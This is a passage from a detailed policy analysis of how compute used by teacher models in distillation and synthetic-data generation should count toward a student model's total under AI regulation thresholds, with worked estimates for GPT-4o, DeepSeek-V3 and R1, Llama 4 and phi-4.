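Chip-hours are least useful when one set of chips does several jobs. Erben and colleagues note that current tools cannot separate how much each of several simultaneous processes uses a chip, so a developer would need dedicated hardware for anything it had to report separately. They prefer the hardware method overall because it is simple and reveals little about a model's design, but say that only the token-based method is detailed enough when a rule depends on the technique used. The generation-only rule is one such rule, since it counts the teacher's inference for the student but not for customers.

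### Estimating an undisclosed teacher from its price

When another company owns the teacher, the developer knows how many tokens it bought but not how many active parameters the teacher has. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) would let developers reasonably estimate the compute from the context and the market value of compute, much as accountants estimate the fair value of an asset that has no exact price. The developer would explain its method in an itemised report, and regulators could publish acceptable methods and margins of error. Casper and colleagues also point out that the amount paid is unambiguous and auditable even when the compute is not.

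The simplest method converts money directly into operations. Erben and colleagues cite Sastry and colleagues (2024) for a cost of about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP, or about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar. We can test this method on the datasets in *Human or Synthetic?* because the models' sizes are known. The datasets cost $1,068 and $2,124, which would convert to 1.5 × 10^21 and 3.0 × 10^21 FLOP. The token counts give 1.5 × 10^20 and 3.1 × 10^20, so the method overestimates both by a factor of about ten. This makes sense because the price also has to cover idle chips and other costs. The result is best read as an upper bound, and only if the provider isn't selling at a loss.

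Another method is to infer the teacher's size from its price and then use the ordinary formula. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk, collected the prices that cloud companies charged for open models around the start of 2025. MIRI's *Observations About LLM Inference Pricing* (2025) takes the cheapest offer for each dense model and finds that a million tokens cost about $0.03 plus $0.02 for every 10 billion parameters. OpenAI charged an average of $4.38 per million tokens for GPT-4o, assuming three input tokens for each output token, which corresponds to about 2 trillion parameters under MIRI's price relationship.

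This is the largest dense model a company could serve at that price without losing money, and OpenAI may well have charged much more than its costs. MIRI estimates that the original GPT-4 sold for between one and ten times its marginal cost. With a tenfold mark-up, the same line gives GPT-4o about 200 billion parameters, which matches Epoch AI's estimate. GPT-4o could also be a mixture-of-experts model. MIRI finds that such models are usually priced like a dense model between their active and total size, often nearer the total, so the number of active parameters could be lower still. The table shows the effect for a developer who buys 10 billion tokens, using the example of a model with one tenth of its parameters active.

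| Assumption about GPT-4o | Active parameters | Generation compute |
|---|---|---|
| Price equals cost, dense | 2 trillion | 4 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Price is ten times cost, dense | 200 billion | 4 × 10^21 FLOP |
| Price is ten times cost, one tenth active | 20 billion | 4 × 10^20 FLOP |

The direct method gives a higher figure. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) lists GPT-4o's output price as $10 per million tokens in September 2026, so the 10 billion tokens would cost $100,000 if the teacher generated all of them. That amount converts to 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1.4 × 10^22 after dividing by the factor of ten from the test above.

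The price data can support a range of about a hundredfold. MIRI found that the most expensive provider of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, charged more than 14 times as much as the cheapest. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) also finds that models with similar numbers of active parameters can have different prices.

Researchers have tried to estimate model size without using prices. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tests how many obscure facts a model knows, since storing them takes parameters. The test was calibrated on 93 open models, and its estimates could be about three times too high or too low. They also track total parameters better than active ones, but the formula needs the active count. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) uses well-known texts that models have memorised and obtains only lower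 bounds. The teacher's owner could resolve the uncertainty by publishing the operations per token, or by giving the figure to a regulator in confidence.

The uncertainty often makes no difference to a student's legal status. The student in Case A used 3 × 10^23 FLOP for its own training, and 10 billion tokens from GPT-4o would add between 0.1 and 13 per cent to that. Even phi-4, with 580 billion tokens of synthetic and rewritten text, would have a total between 8.6 × 10^23 and 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP if GPT-4o processed one token for each token in the data. Both figures are above the Commission's 10^23 line and below the 10^25 threshold.

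Anthropic reported 16 million exchanges. At an assumed 5,000 tokens each, generating them would take 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP with a teacher at the top of the table's range, about a thirtieth of the threshold for systemic risk, and 3.2 × 10^21 FLOP with a teacher at the bottom. This difference could determine whether a small student's total crosses 10^23. To reach 10^25 through generation alone, a developer would need 2.5 trillion tokens from the largest teacher in the table, which would cost $25 million at GPT-4o's output price.

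### Old data and datasets from many models

Synthetic data can outlast the records of how it was made. Erben and colleagues stress that developers can store it for years and use it to train entirely different models. By the time a student trains on it, the people who made it may have left, and the company may have deleted the logs or bought the data from someone who never kept any. No one can tell from the dataset how many samples were discarded or how long the prompts were.

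The problem is likely to grow, because public projects now generate data at very large scale. EuroHPC JU, the European Union's supercomputing body, lists a project with about 2.9 million H100 hours for synthetic data, including roughly a trillion tokens of worked reasoning. Those hours amount to 4 × 10^24 FLOP at 40 per cent of peak speed, or 4 × 10^23 at the 4 per cent implied for REWIRE. A developer who trains on the data in a few years will need to know which estimate is closer. The simplest remedy is for dataset publishers to report each teacher's name and active parameter count, and the number of tokens it processed and generated.

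When a dataset has many teachers, some undisclosed, an upper bound on inference compute may be enough. For a preference dataset like UltraFeedback, which used 17 models, we could assume a million responses of 1,000 tokens each, all from a model with 2 trillion active parameters. The total is 4 × 10^21 FLOP, which is negligible for a student trained with 10^24 FLOP. The same approach is much less helpful for a pre-training corpus of a trillion tokens, where the bound would be 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

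### Can an outsider check the figure?

Most proposals for external checks on compute focus on large training runs, which stand out in a cloud company's billing data. Generation is less conspicuous because, as Erben and colleagues note, inference can run efficiently at smaller, scattered sites. They also warn that a cloud company's data gives only an upper bound on a customer's training compute, and is weaker evidence when the developer and the cloud company are the same firm.

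Researchers have recently become good at telling training from inference. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) placed a current-sensing probe on AI hardware and recorded 930 short traces from 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy on models it had not seen. They also tested four strategies for disguising training as inference, and a version hardened against them caught the training at least 99 per cent of the time for three of the four. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) pursues the same goal using data that the chips already report, and notes that many proposals for regulating compute implicitly assume that somebody can make this distinction reliably.

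These methods can't check generation compute by themselves. A teacher writing training data and a teacher answering customers perform the same operations, and a classifier would label both as inference. The rule counts only the first, so an inspector would also need to know where the output went. At best, measuring all inference gives an upper limit on how much the teacher could have generated for a student. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that the two kinds of work may become harder to tell apart as training methods change. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews 20 mechanisms for governing inference and finds that verification is the main constraint in all four governance scenarios it considers.

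Testing the finished student also can't establish whether its developer reported all the required compute. Erben and colleagues suggest looking for models that perform unusually well for their reported compute, since their developers may have left some out. But a distilled student will often perform this well even if its developer followed the rule, because it benefits from the teacher's training, which the rule excludes.

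Checking the rule therefore depends mainly on the developer's own records. If one company owns the teacher, runs generation as a separate job and keeps its token logs, an auditor can recalculate the total in minutes and compare the logs with the dataset. Checking is hard when the teacher's size is secret or the data came without records, and these cases usually involve text rather than logits. The rule is easiest to check for the largest additions to a student's total, which matter most for the 10^25 threshold. Those additions tend to come from logits, and a developer who has a teacher's logits usually has its weights or its owner's cooperation, and so can find out how many parameters were active.

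## The case for leaving data generation out as well

The records needed to count the compute a teacher uses to write text for a student are often missing. Erben and colleagues would not require them. They would count a teacher's forward passes in some situations, but they would exclude all compute used to generate reusable synthetic text. Excluding it would lower the total for the student in Case A only slightly, from 3.16 × 10^23 to 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and would lower phi-4's from about 1.05 × 10^24 to 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

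### Two questions about each computation

Erben and colleagues start from the presumption that all compute counts unless there is a clear reason to exclude it. For doubtful cases they ask two questions:

1. Does the computation directly update the final model's parameters?
2. Does it create inputs for training that are specific to the model and depend on its current state?

A computation counts if it changes the student's parameters or if its output depends on the student's state. Running a teacher doesn't change the student's parameters, so generation compute counts only if the teacher's output depends on the student's state. The reasoning is that an output tailored to one model at one moment in its training is of little use to any other model, so the compute that produced it should count toward that model's total. A dataset that any developer could train on is more like a standard public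 corpus, and Erben and colleagues would not count the compute used to produce either one.

AlphaGo Zero's self-play is an example of the data-generation compute that proponents want to include. Searching for each move took about 540 times as many operations as training on it. The search didn't change any parameters, but a stronger or weaker network would have produced different training examples, so by the proponents' test all of the search counts.

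Their second case is the preference data for Tülu 405B. AllenAI collected prompts and had the Tülu model and a pool of outside models answer them. Another capable model rated the answers, and AllenAI used the ratings to pair better responses with worse ones. Erben and colleagues exclude all of this because another developer could train a different model on the same prompts, responses and ratings. They count only the training and the frozen copy's scoring of the pairs.

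The frozen copy of Tülu wrote some of the responses and also computed the probabilities used in training. Oddly, the test excludes the responses but counts the probabilities, even though both came from the same parameters. The two differ in whether anyone else could use them, so the question about the model's state is really about reuse.

The amounts of compute are too small to matter here. If the 405-billion-parameter model had written all 150 million tokens of the pairs, generating them would have taken about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. Even if AllenAI had discarded nine tokens for every one it kept, the total would be 0.003 per cent of the original model's training compute. The whole preference stage raised the model's average benchmark score from 58.2 to 61.2. Erben and colleagues warn that techniques using so little compute can still greatly improve particular dangerous capabilities, and they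 would let a regulator demand an account of these techniques regardless of how much compute they use.

Ordinary synthetic text is the third case, and by far the most important for distillation. It updates no parameters until the student trains on it, and a teacher can write it before the student exists. Erben and colleagues compare it to human-written text, which adds only the compute used to train on it to a total. They also note that an auditor would struggle to tell which parts of a dataset a model had written, let alone which model.

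PleIAs's SYNTH corpus, which was used for four models and is now public, fits this description well. Many companies, however, never share their synthetic data and may use it for only one model. The test still excludes the compute used to generate such a dataset, which is reusable in principle but in practice served a single student.

### Buying, downloading and generating

Erben and colleagues also argue that a company that generates synthetic data itself should face the same rule as one that acquires the data elsewhere, since both train on the same text. They regard good synthetic data as a gain in efficiency, like any other improvement in data quality.

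Suppose two companies train identical models with 100 billion parameters on the same 15 trillion tokens, each using 9 × 10^24 FLOP. A teacher model with 200 billion active parameters generated a third of the tokens. The first company ran the teacher itself, which took 2 × 10^24 FLOP, while the second downloaded the finished dataset. If a rule counts only generation that a company performs itself, the first model's total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold for systemic risk, while the second's remains below it at 9 × 10^24.

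Leaving out data-generation compute treats the two companies equally, but so does the generation-only rule, which counts it for both. Equal treatment therefore favours exclusion only when combined with the problem of missing records, because a rule that covers both companies on paper will in practice mainly affect the one that kept its logs.

Casper and colleagues accept some unequal treatment by counting teachers used for distillation but excluding openly available resources. A company that made a public dataset would count the compute used to generate it, while a company that downloaded the dataset would not. This is easier to administer than tracing every public dataset to its source, but it rewards developers for waiting until someone else publishes suitable data.

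### Exempting small items

A developer might be able to leave out generation compute even under a rule that counts it. Erben and colleagues propose exempting operations that total less than 20 per cent of training compute. The developer would certify that everything it had not itemised stayed below that level, and would keep documentation in case the regulator asked for it.

The 20 per cent figure is based on measurement error. The chip-hour and token estimates differ by a factor of 1.4 on average, so their geometric mean differs from each by a factor of √1.4, or about 1.18. Erben and colleagues round this 18 per cent up to 20, because they see little point in tracking amounts smaller than the uncertainty in the total. The comparison is a little generous, since measurement errors can go in either direction, whereas leaving items out always lowers the total.

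Exempt items apparently drop out of the total as well, since Erben and colleagues say that a technique must still count if the regulator specifically asks about it. A model that took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, 18 per cent of it in minor operations, could then be reported at 9.8 × 10^24. The true total is at most 1.25 times the reported one, and the gap matters only for models just above a threshold.

Applied to distillation, the exemption would resolve most disputes about text but none of the large ones about logits. Generation is about 5 per cent of the total in Case A (1.6 × 10^22 of 3.16 × 10^23 FLOP) and 87 per cent in Case B. Phi-4 is almost exactly at the threshold if generation took a quarter as much compute as pre-training, which would make it 20 per cent of the two combined, but GPT-4o's size is far too uncertain to say which side Phi-4 falls on.

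### Do a fixed teacher's logits depend on the student?

The study is inconsistent about logits. Its table of computations that should count includes "knowledge distillation with a teacher that provides soft labels", meaning the teacher's probabilities for each token. The stated reason is that such outputs are tailored to the model's current capabilities, or inseparable from its training, and hard to reuse elsewhere. The measurement annex also includes distillation guided by "model-specific logits", but excludes inference for generating synthetic data. It then lists distillation among the unsolved problems, because access to a teacher's logits or internal representations raises different questions from synthetic text.

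The description in the table is wrong when the teacher no longer changes and the text is chosen in advance. The teacher's probability for the next token depends on the teacher's parameters and the preceding text, and the student influences neither. A developer could compute the logits a year before creating the student and, storage permitting, reuse them for another student with the same vocabulary. Computing them during training is often more convenient but gives the same numbers.

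The annex also allows a developer to exclude operations that "could be performed at any point without affecting training outcomes". Scoring a fixed text with a fixed teacher is such an operation, so applying the test strictly would exclude these logits along with synthetic text, contrary to the table and to the study's own advice on frozen teachers.

Leaving data generation out would cut the total for Case B from 2.3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^23 FLOP. It would also cut Llama 4 Maverick's upper bound for pre-training from 1.5 × 10^25 to 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, assuming that Behemoth learned nothing from Maverick. Behemoth's parameters were changing at the time, but the test is whether its logits depended on Maverick's state.

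The conclusion changes if the teacher grades text that the student has just written. The student answers a prompt, the teacher scores each token of the answer, and the student trains on those scores before answering the next prompt. A different student would have written different answers, and so would the same student after more training. Because the scores depend on the student's current state, much as AlphaGo Zero's search depended on its network, the compute used to produce them counts toward the student's total.

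The table compares the two arrangements for 100 billion tokens, using the 10-billion-parameter student and 200-billion-parameter teacher from the earlier cases.

| Computation | Teacher scores existing text | Teacher scores the student's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Student writes the text | none | 2 × 10^21 |
| Teacher scores it | 4 × 10^22 | 4 × 10^22 |
| Student trains on it | 6 × 10^21 | 6 × 10^21 |
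| Total under a strict reading of the two questions | 6 × 10^21 | 4.8 × 10^22 |

The teacher does the same amount of work in both columns, but the total in one is eight times the total in the other. Reuse explains the difference, but it is not obvious why reuse should matter to a regulator who wants to know how capable the student is, since a student learns just as much from logits that a second student could also use.

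Some cases fall in between. A developer might test a student, find the kinds of problem it gets wrong, and have a teacher write solutions to those problems. The choice of problems depends on the student's state, and Erben and colleagues count selecting data based on a model's current performance. But the solutions are ordinary text that would help many other models. A developer who wanted a low total could use more compute to generate solutions to every type of problem in advance, then classify the result as a reusable dataset.

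The test therefore gives a clear answer for text written in advance and for answers graded during training, but it does not justify the study's distinction between text and logits. Counting a fixed teacher's logits requires a different reason, such as the causal argument that nobody would have run the teacher on that data without the student.

### Existing practice among developers and researchers

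Common practice is closer to leaving data-generation compute out. In early 2025, Casper and colleagues knew of only two public sets of guidelines for counting compute, a draft from the European Commission and one from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They noted that the Forum represents industry interests. The Forum's *Measuring Training Compute* contains nothing on teachers, distillation or synthetic data.

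The Forum's principles could support either side. It recommends reporting models separately unless they have been trained together at least in part, which suggests leaving a frozen teacher out of the student's total. But it excludes recomputation, which repeats operations to save memory, because this does not make the model more capable. It also excludes discarded versions of a model because the final model does not explicitly include information from them. Neither reason applies to a teacher's outputs, which make the student more capable and pass information to it. The Forum also accepts approximations that change the total by less than 5 per cent, a much tighter limit than 20 per cent.

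The brief dates from May 2024, and as of the end of July 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page listed no newer one on compute. The Forum's *Adversarial Distillation*, published in February 2026, treats distillation as a security problem. It describes teachers as computationally expensive but doesn't discuss whether any of that compute should count toward a student.

Epoch AI, whose figures other researchers use widely, adds up pre-training and post-training compute and leaves out synthetic data generation. Epoch AI's *Estimation* includes the training of an earlier model if the new one incorporates it as a component, so the total covers compute for inherited parameters but not for inherited outputs. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records no revision after July 2025. Denain and Wu's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (March 2026) still used this definition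 for Epoch AI and placed synthetic data under other research and development.

They found that final training runs accounted for 9.6 per cent of such compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax. The rest includes synthetic data, experiments and unreleased models. Companies have not published the split, so these figures can't show how much generation compute the usual estimates miss.

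For Epoch AI's purposes, the omission is often harmless. It treats even its most confident estimates as accurate only to within a factor of three, so adding a quarter to phi-4's total would make no practical difference. The omission matters more for logits, since scoring all of Maverick's data once would take 5.6 times as much compute as training Maverick. Epoch AI also doesn't present its convention as the right one for regulation. In its article with Google DeepMind's policy staff, it warns that estimates that ignore distillation and synthetic data may become worse at identifying the most capable models. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) also leaves open whether the compute used to train a larger model should count toward a smaller model that uses its data.

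The proposal to exclude synthetic text also faces a legal objection in Europe. Recital 111 of the AI Act, part of the law's explanatory preamble, includes synthetic data generation in cumulative training compute. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that this tempers their recommendation. Their arguments about reuse and missing records may be good reasons to change the European definition, but a company could not safely rely on them today to leave generation compute out of its total.

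## The case for counting the teacher's training too

A teacher's forward passes take the same number of operations however long it was trained. If the teacher in Case A had trained on 2 trillion tokens instead of 20 trillion, it would have used a tenth of the training compute and been a much worse model. The student's total under the generation-only rule would still be 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP. On this view, the rule counts a minor part of the compute behind the student and omits the most important part, the teacher's training.

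In a joint article, Epoch AI and Google DeepMind's policy staff make the same complaint about existing policies, which usually count only the student's own training run. They argue that the teacher's compute "largely determines what the student model can learn".

The article offers little support for the word "largely". Its main example, DistilBERT, shows that a student can keep most of its teacher's ability, but not how much worse the student would have been with a less thoroughly trained teacher. In Niklaus and colleagues' web-page rewriting experiments, teachers above 1 billion parameters brought no benefit, so the claim can't hold for every kind of synthetic data. The article also doesn't propose adding the teacher's training to the student's total. It recommends research into better compute metrics, more testing of the models themselves, and perhaps regulating companies or applications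 instead, because researchers still don't understand well how each use of compute contributes to capability.

### What Casper and colleagues would count

Casper and colleagues propose that a developer should count all the compute it spends upstream of the final system, including operations that were far removed from the final training run or not strictly necessary. For example, chips perform unnecessary multiplications by zero when a training method randomly switches off parts of a network. Training a teacher is remote from the student's own training, but they argue that it is integral to what the student can do.

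Casper and colleagues are mainly concerned that companies could game the total. If a low total spares a company some regulation, the company has a reason to move compute where nobody counts it. It could train a large teacher, train a student on a modest number of the teacher's outputs, and report only the student's compute. They call this the distillation loophole and think any accounting standard that leaves it open may achieve very little.

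They would exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, such as teaching a model to refuse criminal requests. They would also exempt free, open resources, partly because records for open models and datasets are often too inconsistent to count from, and partly because anyone can use these resources without effort, so every developer already has at least the capability they provide.

The exemption for open resources doesn't cover a developer's own recent releases, for instance those from the six months before work on the new model began. Otherwise a company could publish a half-trained model, download it and continue training with its count reset to zero. Companies that formally collaborate on a model count as one developer, so they can't avoid this rule by dividing the work.

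Applied to Case A, these principles give very different totals depending on who owns the teacher:

| Teacher | Does its training count? | Student's total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own, not openly released | yes | 2.4 × 10^25 |
| Developer's own, openly released in the last six months | yes | 2.4 × 10^25 |
| Developer's own, openly released before that | no | 3.2 × 10^23 |
| Another company's open model | no | 3.2 × 10^23 |
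| Another company's closed model | apparently not | 3.2 × 10^23 |

The last row is an interpretation. Casper and colleagues count the compute a developer uses through its own work, purchases and partnerships. That includes the compute used to answer its queries to an outside model, but apparently not the compute the outside company used to train that model. If so, phi-4's total would be the same as under the generation-only rule, even though training GPT-4o took far more compute. The rule would close the loophole only for companies that train their own teachers, not for those that buy access to someone else's, including the three Chinese firms in Anthropic's report.

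### DeepSeek-V3 and the $6 million figure

Casper and colleagues illustrate the loophole with DeepSeek-V3, which was released in December 2024 and became famous for costing about $6 million. They conclude that the project looked far cheaper than it was, because V3 learned partly from R1, DeepSeek's stronger reasoning model, and the $6 million leaves out R1's training.

The figure comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which lists 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips at an assumed $2 per hour, or $5.576 million. Pre-training accounts for $5.328 million of that, and post-training, the stage in which V3 learned from R1, for $10,000.

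The order in which DeepSeek built its models weakens the example considerably. It first pre-trained V3-Base, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company then trained R1 from V3-Base, mostly with reinforcement learning. Most of the compute behind R1 is therefore V3-Base's pre-training, which is already in V3's $5.576 million. R1's own training added 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000, including an experimental predecessor called R1-Zero. Adding this to V3's bill raises it by 5 per cent, to $5.87 million. Adding the full cost of R1 would give more than $11 million, but would count V3-Base twice.

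Outsiders could not have known this in early 2025. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1*, written before DeepSeek published its hours, estimated that R1 cost about $1 million on top of V3. It assumed 65,536 answers per training step, whereas DeepSeek later reported 512. Even $1 million would have added less than a fifth to V3's cost.

R1 also learned from V3. DeepSeek used the finished V3 to clean up reasoning examples for R1's first training stage, to judge whether some of its answers were correct, and to compare pairs of responses for its reward model. It also reused part of V3's fine-tuning data. The R1 released in January 2025 therefore can't be the model that taught V3. The V3 report describes that teacher as "an internal DeepSeek-R1 model". It may have been R1-Zero, since both produced accurate but badly formatted answers. If it was built on an older base model, V3's figure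 leaves out that model's pre-training.

V3 certainly had an older teacher as well, DeepSeek-V2.5, which generated V3's training answers for creative writing, role-play and simple questions. V2.5 has 21 billion active parameters, so training it on even just 2 trillion tokens would have taken 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, probably more than R1's own training. DeepSeek had released V2.5 only a few months earlier, so its training would count under the exception for recent releases. The larger omission in Casper and colleagues' example may therefore be V2.5, which they don't mention.

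The circular history also creates a problem for any rule that adds a teacher's total to its student's. V3's total would include R1's, which would include V3's, and the sum would never end. A developer can avoid this by listing computations instead of models and counting each one once. The itemised reports that Casper and colleagues want would do that, because they list activities such as pre-training and data curation separately.

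Counting R1 or V2.5 is unlikely to bring V3's total close to 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek's figure also excludes earlier research and small-scale experiments, which may well have used more compute than either model. Casper and colleagues treat basic research as a grey area, but counting it could change totals a great deal. If the three companies whose research and development spending Epoch AI analysed attributed all their research and development compute to the models they released, their totals would rise four- to tenfold.

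Llama 4 Maverick is a better example of the loophole because Meta owned its teacher, Behemoth. If the tokens in the two models' shared forward passes were all different, Behemoth trained on at least 11 trillion tokens, which took at least 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP. Counting the teacher's training would put Maverick over the European threshold for systemic risk. It would also settle how to treat the shared passes, which would count as part of Behemoth's training.

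### Many students, secret teachers and weak students

One objection is that regulators would count the same teacher many times. If a teacher trained with 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP had fifty students, its training would appear in fifty totals, adding up to 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP. As with Maverick's shared forward passes, this matters little when a threshold applies to one model at a time. The practical burden is more serious, since all fifty students would exceed the European threshold and each would need its own evaluations. Casper and colleagues recognise that testing near-identical models is wasteful and suggest that policymakers could regulate developers or families of models instead, but they don't work out how. Students of one teacher can also differ much more than the lightly modified copies they have in mind.

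Secrecy is a problem mainly for proposals that would count an outside company's training. A student's developer can roughly estimate the compute behind its own queries, but it has no records of how long the teacher trained. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* suggests applying the full obligations to any student whose teacher was above the threshold, whatever the student's own total. The developer would then need only a yes or no from the teacher's owner or a regulator, instead of a count of the teacher's training operations.

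Even a yes-or-no answer is hard to get when a developer doesn't know which models its training data came from. DeepSeek says it pre-trained V3-Base on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add synthetic data, but it found that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. A rule covering every teacher would therefore apply to almost any model trained on recent web pages. The exemption for free, open resources avoids this, which is a good reason to keep it even though it treats some similar student models differently.

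I find the problem of weak students the hardest to answer. DeepSeek fine-tuned several small open models on the same 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares four of these students, all based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. The table shows their scores on AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, and two estimates of their compute. The estimates assume that each base model was trained on 18 trillion tokens and that V3-Base and R1 together took 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

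| Student | Generation-only total | Total with teacher training | AIME score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 1.6 × 10^23 | 3.6 × 10^24 | 28.9% |
| 7 billion | 7.6 × 10^23 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 55.5% |
| 14 billion | 1.5 × 10^24 | 5.0 × 10^24 | 69.7% |
| 32 billion | 3.5 × 10^24 | 6.9 × 10^24 | 72.6% |

R1 itself scored 79.8 per cent. With the teacher's training included, the smallest student's total is slightly higher than the largest student's total without it, although the largest student solves far more of the problems. Adding the same large number to every student's total hides most of the difference between the students. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad range of abilities, so a total that includes the teacher's training is probably most misleading for the smallest students.

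The generation-only totals have the opposite fault, because they barely reflect R1's role in teaching these models. Generating the 800,000 examples took about 3 × 10^20 FLOP, not counting answers that DeepSeek threw away. That is about 0.2 per cent of the smallest student's total and 0.01 per cent of the largest's.

Casper and colleagues' principles would produce a stranger result. The Qwen models' pre-training would be exempt because DeepSeek got them for free from another company, but R1's training would count because R1 was DeepSeek's own new model. All four students would then have totals of about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, despite a twentyfold difference in size. If another developer made the same 32-billion-parameter student a year later, R1's training would be exempt too. Only generation and fine-tuning would count, at roughly 2 × 10^21 FLOP, so two equally capable models could have totals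 more than a thousandfold apart.

### What a threshold is for

That gap is easier to defend if a threshold measures what a developer has added to the resources already available to everyone, but it makes no sense if the threshold is meant to track the model's capabilities. Casper and colleagues deliberately take no position on what obligations thresholds should trigger, and much of the dispute over whether to count the teacher's training comes from disagreement on that question.

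One possible purpose of counting compute is to find the companies that use the most, since they are the likeliest to build the most capable models. In a joint article, Epoch AI and Google DeepMind staff expect the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing among the largest users of compute, and say compute metrics could help choose models for scrutiny rather than predict their exact abilities. *Beyond Training* likewise considers thresholds a useful pre-screen. A threshold already catches the teacher in Case A, at 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and the regulator knows its owner. Counting the teacher again for each student would identify no new large user of compute. A firm that buys text from an outside teacher would go unnoticed, but it hasn't used much compute either.

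This reasoning requires the law to cover teachers that never go on sale. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* describes an "incognito" teacher, which a company trains above the threshold and keeps in-house while selling a student that falls below it. Whether this tactic works depends on whether regulators look for unreleased models and check the compute that companies report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the European Union, the United States and Britain all rely on companies' own figures and have no independent technical way to tell whether a company has used distillation to stay below a threshold.

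The other purpose is to find every model above a certain level of capability. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* leans toward this purpose, since it aims to cover students that would have crossed the threshold if their developers had trained them to the same level without a teacher. Knowing about the teacher isn't enough for this purpose, because people can misuse the student directly, and its developer may be a different company in a different country. The regulator would miss a capable student with a total of 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

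Heim and Koessler object to counting even the compute used for fine-tuning and other improvements after pre-training, because the scaling laws behind compute thresholds relate performance to pre-training compute alone. Their objection applies more strongly to a teacher's training, which is the pre-training of a different model. But those laws describe models that learn without a teacher, so they don't show that a distilled student's own pre-training compute reliably predicts its capability.

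## How much capability the counted operations carry

If compute totals predicted capability equally well for all models, a distilled student would perform about as well as an ordinarily trained model with the same total. Several studies allow at least a partial check of this because they compare a distilled student with a model of the same size trained without a teacher.

### Distillation against ordinary pre-training

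As noted earlier, Busbridge and colleagues can include or leave out each of the teacher's two costs. Without their correction for small models, the formula is

total = 6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × (a × D_S + 3 × b × D_T)

Setting a to 1 counts the forward passes that produce the logits, and setting b to 1 counts the teacher's training. A value between 0 and 1 counts only part of the corresponding compute.

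They trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and fitted a scaling law to the results. They then used the law to predict the best student of a given size for each compute budget. The baseline is a model of the same size, with the whole budget used for ordinary training.

| a | b | Situation | Does distillation beat ordinary training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | The teacher and its logits cost nothing extra | Yes, up to a certain budget |
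| 1 | 0 | The teacher exists but has to be run | Yes, up to a certain budget |
| 0 | 1 | The teacher needs training, and many students reuse its logits | No |
| 1 | 1 | The teacher needs training and serves one student | No |

With a = 1 and b = 0, the formula is the generation-only rule. Below the crossover budget, a student with a well-chosen teacher predicts text better than an ordinary model with the same total, so the rule understates what the student gained. Ordinary training catches up at the crossover, which takes more compute to reach for larger students.

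When the teacher's training is counted in full, distillation never outperforms ordinary training with the same total compute. Busbridge and colleagues say this is to be expected, since otherwise training a teacher first would work better than training on the data directly. A distilled student can therefore be no more capable than a model trained ordinarily with the student's full total. For the student in Case B, that total is 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, 11 times its total under the generation-only rule. The amount of ordinary training needed to match the student could be far less than the full total.

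The ceiling may not hold for every kind of distillation. In these experiments, teacher and student learned from different parts of the same collection of web pages, and the researchers measured how well the student predicted such text. A commercial teacher may have learned from data the student's developer could not get, or from reinforcement learning, and could pass on skills that more web pages would not teach.

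Busbridge and colleagues also found that the teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's own prediction error. Two teachers with the same error should therefore produce equally good students, but if one is half the size and was trained for longer, it uses half as much generation compute. Under the generation-only rule, a developer can lower the counted total by training a smaller teacher for longer, because this moves operations from generation, which the rule counts, to teacher training, which it omits. Developers already have a reason to do this, since a smaller teacher takes less compute to run. In the best plans that Busbridge and colleagues calculated for a single student, the teacher grows until it is slightly larger than the student, and any extra compute then goes into training the teacher on more tokens.

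### DeepSeek-R1's students and reinforcement learning

Most recent evidence concerns a different use of distillation, in which a pre-trained student learns to reason by training on a teacher's worked answers. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek trained one copy of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B base model on R1's answers and, as a baseline, another with reinforcement learning and no teacher.

The distilled copy trained for two or three passes over the 800,000 examples mentioned earlier. They average 5,355 tokens each, or 4.3 billion in all. The earlier figure of about 3 × 10^20 FLOP covers only writing those tokens once with R1's 37 billion active parameters. DeepSeek used more compute than that because it sampled several answers to each reasoning prompt and kept only correct ones. It reports spending 5,000 hours on H800 chips to create the data. The figures for three of the synthetic datasets examined earlier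 imply that generation ran at 3 to 13 per cent of the chips' peak speed. At those rates, and with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, 5,000 hours comes to between 5 × 10^20 and 2.3 × 10^21 FLOP. The upper figure is 0.07 per cent of the 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP used to pre-train R1's base model.

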